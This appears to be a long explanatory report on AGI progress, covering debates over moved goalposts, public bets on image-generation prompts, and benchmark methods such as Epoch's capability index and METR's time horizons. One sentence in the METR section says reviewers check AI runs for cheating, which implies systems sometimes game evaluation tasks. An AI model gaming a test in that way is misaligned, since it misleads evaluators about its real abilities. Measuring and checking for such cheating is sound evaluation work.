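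His next venture, AMI Labs, counts against the objection, however. It raised $1.03 billion to pursue world models, and investors probably would not have paid that much for an unproven approach before ChatGPT made AI so valuable. One view in a discussion among readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten is that if present methods stalled, companies would move far more of their researchers to the search for a new approach. If so, crowding out delays the alternatives most while present methods are still advancing, which is when the alternatives are least needed.

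Chollet's figure is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast. According to Summify, which summarises podcasts, he now predicts AGI by 2030. If OpenAI set the field back by five to ten years, AGI would otherwise have arrived by 2025 at the latest, and perhaps by 2020. His figure is probably better read as a complaint about priorities than as an estimate. Some crowding out certainly happened, but the extra resources look much larger than the loss.

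### What image generation adds

Language models had already gained many abilities by learning to predict text. The image generators showed that a similar method, training a large neural network on a huge collection of examples, also worked for pictures. That made it less likely that the success with text was due to some peculiarity of language.

Image generators also had to connect words to visual structure. To draw "a red conical block on top of a grey cubic block", a system must attach each colour to the right shape and put the shapes in the right order. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Imagen failed on a longer version of that prompt in 2022, and Marcus found that Imagen 4 came close but still got it wrong. Early systems could easily draw an astronaut on a horse, though. The difference suggests that they had learned which arrangements are common in captioned pictures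 better than they had learned what "riding" means.

Image quality improved very quickly. In 2022, Midjourney produced crude images when asked for an otter on a plane using wifi. Two years later, Google's Veo 2 could make a convincing video of the scene. But generating a picture is a poor test of most of what AGI requires. The generator turns one description into one image. It doesn't have to remember anything from last week, choose between actions, or deal with the results of a bad choice. Nor is it pursuing a goal in surroundings that respond to it, although removing noise over many steps may look like planning.

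Even a perfect video generator might not be able to act in the world. A report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, argues that passively watching video does not teach an agent how to act, because an agent learns what causes what by trying things and seeing what happens (AAAI, 2025). The argument appears in a chapter on AI with a physical body, which adds that an agent does not strictly need a body to learn this way.

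People who shortened their AGI timelines in 2022 because of Midjourney were probably reacting to the wrong system. GPT-3 had been better evidence of generality for two years, although Midjourney's pictures were striking and anyone could judge them at a glance.

### The steps after 2022

The models of late 2026 are larger than those of 2022, but the most important addition was reasoning training. Developers give a model a problem with a checkable answer, let it write out a long chain of steps, and adjust the network to make the kinds of chain that led to correct answers more likely. This had not worked well with earlier models, because one early mistake spoiled the whole chain and the model seldom reached an answer worth reinforcing. OpenAI made it work with o1 in 2024.

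Chollet thought that o3, which followed o1, was searching through possible chains of reasoning, and that this was a real departure from "memorize, fetch, apply". He also thought o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled. A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length without such examples, by trial and error on problems whose answers could be checked. The comparable stage of training for DeepSeek's better-known model, R1, probably used only about $1 million worth of computing.

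Models next gained tools, so they can now write a program, run it and read the result. Agents repeat such steps many times, using each result to choose the next action, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown quickly. In one version of the ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards and to compare its predictions with what happened.

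*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that LeCun said in April that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. Five months later, Astra was building small world models, in his sense of the term, for games it had never seen. Those games have exact rules that fit in a few lines of code. LeCun's main examples, pouring a drink and driving through a snowstorm, have no such rules, so Astra's work doesn't address them.

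The sceptics were right that progress needed some new ideas. Four years of making the GPT models larger and better raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from 0% to 5%, and there is little reason to think that four more would have raised it to 80%. But the new ideas arrived within about two years of ChatGPT, and they were fairly modest, since learning by trial and error is a decades-old technique. They also depended on the earlier work. Reasoning training succeeds when the model can already get some answers right, and large-scale text prediction made that possible.

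This suggests that the 2022 models were necessary for AGI, at least on the path developers have taken, but not sufficient. A forecast then depends on how many more additions AGI needs and how hard they are to find.

The strongest candidate for a missing ability is learning on the job. The numbers adjusted during a model's training normally stay fixed after release. The model can keep notes, but it doesn't gradually get better at a job the way a new employee does. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), considers this a basic flaw. Enthusiasts often cite his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that the lesson counts against language models. He said they learn to predict what a person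 would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal that would make one action better than another. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them.

Reasoning training partly addresses this, since the model learns from its own attempts to reach a kind of goal, such as a correct proof or a working program. But that learning happens during training, on problems that developers chose. One participant in the Astral Codex Ten discussion argues that no amount of such training will produce a continual learner, which needs a different architecture from the start. Astra's scores show that good notes and a longer memory can substitute for learning over the course of a game. It is still unknown whether they can do so over a year in an office, which may be the most important question for definitions of AGI based on desk jobs.

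### Do most researchers think scaling is enough?

People who doubt that language models lead to AGI often cite the AAAI's survey, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the accompanying report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. According to The Decoder, 67% of the participants were from academia and 53% from North America, so the survey is less informative about the companies that build the largest models. Participants could also choose which topics to answer, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, for example, and the report describes them as a self-selected group.

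Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the result as a verdict on large language models, but the question was about current AI approaches. It is also unclear what "scaling up" covers. A respondent in early 2025 might have counted reasoning training as a current approach or as the kind of new idea that scaling lacked. The progress of the next two years contradicts the majority under the first reading and supports it under the second.

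The article also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". In March 2025 this was a reasonable description of simply making models larger, but it would not fit what reasoning training and agents have added since.

The survey also didn't settle when AGI will arrive, although people often quote it as if it did. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* reports that Chollet thinks the era of simply scaling up models is over but still expects AGI by 2030. LeCun agrees about scaling, but told his audience at Brown that in five years we might "at the very best" be convinced that we are on a good path. Both would presumably have answered the AAAI question the same way, but they disagree about how soon someone will find what is missing.

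## Have the goalposts been moved?

When AI passes a test that sceptics once took seriously, enthusiasts often accuse them of moving the goalposts, or changing the standard for success after AI has met it. The complaint is much older than ChatGPT. AI researchers use the term "AI effect" for the pattern in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine intelligence to preserve humanity's distinction, dismissing each skill a machine acquires as merely mechanical. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports his argument, along with a suggestion from the writer's friend that if someone took today's AI back to 1995, most people there would consider it at least as intelligent as a human.

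The friend is probably right. But people in 1995 had only had fluent conversations with other people, who can also remember last week and learn a new job, so they would have assumed that a fluent machine could do the same. Whether a change to the standard is fair depends on the reason for it, and someone who changes it because that assumption proved false has learned something.

### Chess, conversation and puzzles

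For decades, people treated skill at chess as an easily measured proxy for thinking. In 1979, Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everybody at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and chess soon lost its place in arguments about machine intelligence.

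People were right to move that goalpost. Deep Blue showed in 1997 that a machine could play superb chess without the other abilities people had associated with it. Under the old standard, Deep Blue would have counted as general machine intelligence.

The best-known test dates from 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine. If the judge cannot reliably tell them apart, the machine passes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. In each game, a judge had up to five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose the one that seemed human. The researchers gave some systems only a brief instruction to pass as human and told others to play a nerdy, laid-back 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly answers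 in fewer than five words.

| System | Instructions | Share of games in which the judge chose it over the real person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Play the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Brief | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | None (it follows fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played a character, judges took it for the human more often than they did the actual humans. This is weak evidence of general intelligence. The same model lost most of its games without the character, although it knew just as much. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, and some judges chose ELIZA because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was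 human.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. They don't accept that GPT-4.5 won through simple tricks alone, because to win each game it had to seem more human than a real person. That is a fair point, but the median game had eight messages, which leaves little room for anything except style.

Scientific American treats the muted reaction to this result as an instance of the AI effect. But many people had rejected the Turing test long before anything passed it. Critics argued in 1964 that human judges are too fallible, and the Metaculus question from 2020 requires a much stricter version of the test. People who held those views did not move the goalposts in 2025. Anyone who had accepted Turing's own version, for which he suggested five minutes, and then dismissed the result should explain why, and ELIZA's score is a good reason.

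The ARC-AGI puzzles can look like an extreme case of the AI effect. OpenAI's o3 did well on the first set in December 2024, and three months later ARC Prize announced a second. The third set, the games without instructions, followed in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. After GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September, ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI and turned to what it should test next.

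In its defence, ARC Prize says it never promised anything else. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The series of tests also follows from Chollet's criterion for AGI, because checking whether AI meets that criterion means continually trying to devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. AI can still meet it, because test writers may one day be unable to devise such tasks.

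Before the launch, ARC Prize guessed that one difference between AI and people might be that AI would need many more moves, even in games it solved. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra instead needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average.

A real change of standard may be coming, however. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, tasks that few ordinary people would find easy. Such a test could be very useful for judging whether an intelligence explosion is near, but a system could fail it without lacking any ability that most people have.

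### Fair and unfair revisions

People usually accuse "the critics" as a group of moving the goalposts, but a group can seem to change its standard when none of its members has. Suppose one critic has always considered chess the mark of intelligence, another conversation, and a third the ability to learn a new job. The first concedes when machines master chess, and the second when they master conversation. Journalists looking for a sceptic quote each critic in turn, and readers conclude that the sceptics have changed their standard twice. Showing that a particular critic moved the goalposts requires a record of what that person said beforehand.

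In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus repeats his May 2023 definition of AGI, which calls for an intelligence that is both general and flexible, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond)" a person's. He says that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, approved the definition at the time, and that his goalposts have not moved since. The wording has stayed the same, but it contains no threshold, so two people could watch the same system make the same mistakes and disagree about whether its reliability is "comparable".

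In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, comparing it to Deep Blue's chess victory. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean, neither of which has a close equivalent in medicine or business.

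Marcus's objection dates back to at least 2024, when he predicted that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. In October 2026, after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of proof-checking with no generality at all, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell which.

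Two of his arguments are weaker. His comparison with Deep Blue fits the proof-checking machinery better than it fits Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general language model. He also argued that a real AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. But no mathematician had managed the proof alone in 167 years, so needing help with it can't show that a system falls short of human ability.

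The mathematician Olle Häggström heard a much worse argument at a party less than a week after the news. A fellow researcher told him that AI is incapable of genuine creativity because no AI has ever *posed* a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, points out that AI could hardly have met this standard yet, because mathematicians take years to decide that a question is important and the best models have been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year. The standard also appeared only after the proof. Häggström thinks goalposts have never moved so frantically, but one conversation can't establish how common this is.

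A change of standard is more convincing when its supporters can name the ability that the old test was meant to detect and show that the system that passed still lacks it. This was easy to do after Deep Blue. Häggström's colleague named an ability, creativity, but had no way to show that it was missing.

### Declaring victory by lowering the bar

Sceptics also complain that enthusiasts announce AGI by redefining it as whatever AI can already do. In October 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had, in effect, arrived. They wrote that leading language models could perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be put in words and has a measurable result. Marcus replied that the models could not reliably write a biography without inventing facts, or play chess at grandmaster level without making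 illegal moves.

Both replies were good in 2023, since both tasks fit the wording of the claim. The biography was the better example because most literate adults can summarise a person's life without making things up, while hardly anyone plays chess like a grandmaster.

Marcus also objects to economic definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He calls this a retreat from the older emphasis on flexibility, because a company could automate every job with a separate specialised system and never build anything general. His reasoning is sound, but OpenAI published its charter in 2018, five years before Marcus wrote his definition, so the dates don't support the charge that OpenAI lowered the standard.

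His argument is stronger when he discusses a later report that OpenAI and Microsoft were considering a definition of AGI based on $100 billion in profits. He points out that the iPhone would have met that definition long ago. Both companies have a financial interest in how AGI is defined. Under an agreement they updated in October 2025, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify the declaration. Scientific American asks how the panel will decide.

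Toner explains the disagreement without assuming bad faith on either side. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and argues that today's best systems are now inside it, meeting some people's definitions but falling well short of others'. She notes that in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

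People who meant different things by AGI could discuss it for twenty years without trouble, because their differences had no practical effect while every version was far away. Similarly, passengers bound for different parts of London can agree on how far away it is when they are 300 kilometres out. Once they reach the suburbs, their answers may differ, and each may be right about their own destination.

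If Toner is right, asking whether AGI has arrived will mostly produce arguments about words. She recommends that people name the milestone that matters for their purpose, such as AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. If so, two people can reach opposite verdicts on the same system because they define AGI differently, without either having moved the goalposts, though this doesn't excuse anyone who committed to one definition and then switched.

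### A bet on five pictures

One argument about moving goalposts led to a bet with written terms, repeated scoring and a winner. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most objects but often muddled the relations between them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. It drew roughly the right objects in the wrong arrangements. It lacked compositionality, the ability to build a correct whole out of specified parts.

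Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor disagreed. Vitor thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", in other words as hard as building AGI. They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a stained-glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
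- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick;
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, they would give each prompt to the best available image generator ten times. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

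Three months later, Alexander declared that he had won the bet. *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (Alexander) counts Google's Imagen as successful on the cat, llama and basketball images. Imagen could not be used to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. Many readers objected.

Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, then asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a round object on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. When the company separately asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures, nobody mentioned lipstick or a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

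*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander) traces the scores from there.

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | About 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

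GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

Forecasters had expected this sooner. A prediction market had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%. Both questions depended on the judgement of Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, and some traders were furious when he counted only two prompts as successes in January 2024. But the images still showed no bell on the llama's tail and no key in the raven's mouth. The forecasters had probably overestimated the image generators, the judge's leniency, or both.

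The December 2024 score is a good argument for an outside judge. Alexander gave Imagen 3 credit for the cat, the llama and the basketball, the same three prompts he had credited to the original Imagen. His scoring therefore showed no progress in Google's generators in more than two years, although the later pictures were far better.

The rule was also more generous than it looks. Suppose a generator draws each scene correctly only one time in ten. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, which gives it about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts and winning the bet. This didn't matter because GPT-4o hardly needed the extra tries, but a close result would have been weak evidence about reliability.

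### Had AI mastered composition?

Vitor's claim that the prompts were AI-complete looks wrong. If it were right, GPT-4o would have been AGI, and hardly anyone thinks it was. The win therefore suggests that the task was easier than Vitor thought, and is much weaker evidence that AGI is near.

Alexander concluded more broadly that whenever people had said AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI had then done it with better pattern-matching, and that understanding may just be matching deep enough patterns. He also reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He expected AI to solve the problem when it could plan a picture in stages and check each stage against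 the prompt.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them, deliberately or not. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when Marcus gave it a new prompt asking for a line of five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a doctor carrying a wheelless bicycle and a child carrying a donkey.

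Marcus is right that five famous prompts can't establish a general skill. But his own prompt doesn't show that GPT-4o had memorised them, because it was harder as well as new, with more figures, three of the five having the wrong number of parts. A test for memorisation would need new prompts of about the same difficulty, such as a man in a kitchen with a parrot on his head and a spoon in its beak. Marcus reports one such result, in which GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it. A single success is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model had learned something that transfers to new prompts.

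He predicted that at the end of 2027 people would still easily find clear failures of composition, "because of limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models).

### Image generators in 2026

Image generators can now draw Marcus's most famous example, a horse riding an astronaut. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro can both do it from a prompt on which the GPT-4o generator failed, though the prompt said three times that the horse was on top. In April 2026, Willison (2026) published a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. By then the horse and astronaut example had been public for four years, so Marcus's worry about familiar prompts applies to it too.

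Image generators have improved more slowly at drawing objects with unusual parts. In November 2024, testers asked ChatGPT three times for a violin without a bridge, and it drew the bridge each time. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that ChatGPT got this right by July 2025. Keleher asks every new generator for a spider missing its left front leg, and writes in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* that the 2026 model came closest because it removed a leg, though the wrong one.

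In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) tested composition more systematically. They asked four image generators for scenes of simple coloured shapes, one picture per prompt, and two people marked every object in the 3,887 pictures. The best generator satisfied 98% of conditions on single objects, such as "no object is a sphere", but only 53% of the hardest conditions on relations, such as "only red objects can be to the right of any object".

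The best generator's success rate fell from 84% on prompts with one condition to 20% on prompts with several. No prompt contained more than six conditions, and a generator with an independent 84% chance of meeting each one would meet all six about 35% of the time (0.84^6). The lower result suggests that meeting several conditions at once adds difficulty of its own, although the combined prompts may also have contained harder conditions on average. This fits Alexander's comparison with working memory.

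*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image generators on 801 prompts meant to be as hard as possible. On GenEval, an older test of composition, the best scores had risen from 61% in 2023 to about 90%. On the new prompts, Nano Banana Pro did best among ordinary image generators, with 23.9% of its pictures meeting every condition. OpenAI's generators improved with each version, scoring 5.2%, 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9%.

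These scores don't show that image generators are worse than people. Few people could draw 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, or work out a molecule's structure from its chemical notation. But anyone who can draw a compass can make its needle point toward the setting sun, and the generators usually got that wrong.

Hu and colleagues also tested something close to Alexander's suggestion. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts before passing them to OpenAI's newest generator, the generator's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. Its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that required an unstated calculation, like the dice, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall, at 40.5%, by writing programs that drew the pictures, though its pictures were less attractive.

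With a year to go, the first half of Marcus's prediction looks safe, at least for image generators. His explanation, which is the second half, looks doubtful because giving a language model more of the work should not have helped so much if the remaining failures were due to limits inherent in language models.

### Writing a fair test

Both sides accepted the result of Alexander's bet because they had agreed on the prompts, pass mark, date and judge in advance. But they had not specified whether a robot could count as a farmer, how orange a basketball could look and still count as red, or what to conclude from a win.

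Marcus himself has made a bet that fills this last gap. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage), they agree that AI systems able to do eight of them by the end of 2027 would be "strong evidence" of generality. Four are tasks they would expect an ordinary adult to manage, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game. Two are expert-level tasks, writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. The other four are at the limits of human ability and include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries.

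If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those stakes, Brundage should want the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an early forecast of 17%. At the end of 2025, Marcus counted at most four tasks that any system had solved.

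A system that could do every task on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would score six out of ten, which is below the pass mark, so Brundage would lose. A win for Marcus would therefore be much weaker evidence against the claim that AI is general than a win for Brundage would be for it.

The terms also leave much to a panel of judges, whom the two must agree on. This is sensible for films and novels, but it is harder to see how a panel could recognise a "paradigm-shifting" discovery within months, since scientists often need years to do so. Häggström found the same difficulty in his colleague's standard.

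Marcus and Brundage have since amended the terms. A minor change specified that the biographies and obituaries in the third task should match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. A larger one concerned the tenth task, which was to translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited the task to proofs that rest on mathematics already in computer-checked libraries and proposed a test of 20 papers, all of which the AI must get right. This change repaired the criteria rather than moving the goalposts, because they agreed on it publicly and long before the deadline, not in 2028 at the request of whoever was losing.

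Keeping the questions secret addresses Marcus's complaint about public prompts. Nature describes First Proof, a mathematics test for which ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not yet published, so no model could have seen the answer. An earlier trial in February also used new problems, but anyone could enter with any system, and the organisers could not check whether people had helped. Secrecy therefore helps little unless someone also supervises the test. Each set of questions also works only once, because publishing the results usually means publishing the questions.

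Many published forecasts meet none of these conditions. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions, which the people who made them will grade in a year. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Toner says some definitions of AGI have already been met, so the graders could call this prediction correct today. They could also call it wrong even if AI did all office work, by choosing a definition that includes all physical work. Their past grading gives little reason to trust their judgment in vague cases. They gave partial credit for a prediction that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time."

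A better prediction on the same list of nine is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the model. This prediction specifies an ability, learning on the job, and a measurable quantity.

A forecaster could make "AGI 2027" gradable by borrowing from the LEAP panel's definition. The forecast could be that, by 31 December 2027, a single system on public sale will outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of a set of unpublished tasks from fifty desk jobs. The system would get one attempt at each task and could cost at most five times as much as a human, and judges named when the forecast is made would decide the result. The forecaster could also state how the result would change their other estimates. For example, success would raise their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by 2030 from 20%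 to 50%, and failure would lower it to 10%. These estimates are consistent if they give success a 25% chance, because the weighted average of 50% and 10% is then the original 20%.

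## How is progress toward general intelligence measured?

To find out how fast AI is improving, researchers need measurements they can repeat on every new system, whereas a bet gives only one answer on one date. Most of these measurements start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

### Benchmarks and the S-curve

To build a benchmark, researchers choose an ability, collect tasks that seem to require it and decide how to score the answers. They often test people on the same tasks for comparison. This method assumes that the tasks represent the ability, which is a safer assumption for people than for AI. A person who passes a law exam can usually also keep track of a client's case for a month, but a model that passes may not be able to.

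A benchmark saturates when the leading systems score so near the maximum that their results no longer show which is better. According to Sarma and colleagues, this often happens within two years of release. Test writers tend to choose questions just beyond the abilities of current systems, so systems need to improve only a little to answer them. Developers also aim for high scores on well-known tests, and questions leak into training data, a problem known as contamination. Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions every month, generating tasks during testing and strictly controlling access to some question sets.

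Even an uncontaminated score is easy to misread. Suppose a system improves steadily. While it is weaker than most of the questions require, its score barely moves. The score then climbs quickly as the system reaches the difficulty of the typical question, and flattens when only the hardest remain. The result is an S-curve, usually written as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

where C is the system's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. On this curve, equal gains in capability multiply the *odds* of a correct answer (the score divided by one minus the score) by equal amounts.

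| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 50% to 67% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 96% to 98% | 24 | 49 | 2.0 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller on a chart. AI can improve for years while its score stays near zero, and it can keep improving after its score levels off near 100%.

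### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since each benchmark is informative for only a few years, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Examiners use the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers. The index uses the formula above, plus a number for how steeply each benchmark's scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores.

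The method depends on models that have scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. If both benchmarks are equally steep, the formula puts the old model one unit above the easy benchmark and two units below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. A new model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%. This puts it one unit above the hard benchmark and three units above the old model, so the formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

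Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (2025) has 150. By mid-2026, the best models had about 161 points and were gaining about 15 a year. A steady trend makes a change of pace easier to notice. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such a change at Anthropic, whose models have recently gained points about twice as fast as before.

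The index uses one number to describe a model. If a new model is far better at programming but no better at writing, its index rises moderately, which understates the gain in programming and hides the lack of one in writing. The index also can't measure abilities that none of its benchmarks test, however many benchmarks it includes. No one knows how many points would amount to AGI.

### METR's time horizon

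METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The original 170 tasks ranged from recognising which of several files is a shell script, which takes a person seconds, to making a trading simulation run much faster, which takes about eight hours.

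METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. The AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-curve to the results:

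chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success.

For example, a system might have a 50% horizon of 15 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. The curve then implies a 30% chance of success on a task that takes a person 40 hours, and a 99% horizon of only about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no system could reach 99% at any length. Still, a 50% horizon of 15 hours offers little assurance to an employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100.

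The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI system can work unsupervised, but AI systems typically finish several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people who supplied the times were new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Employees who know a project well might do the same work much faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of their usual work.

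The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so METR's chart overstates their progress in those years. The assumption holds fairly well above 30 minutes, and the horizon has kept growing fast in that range.

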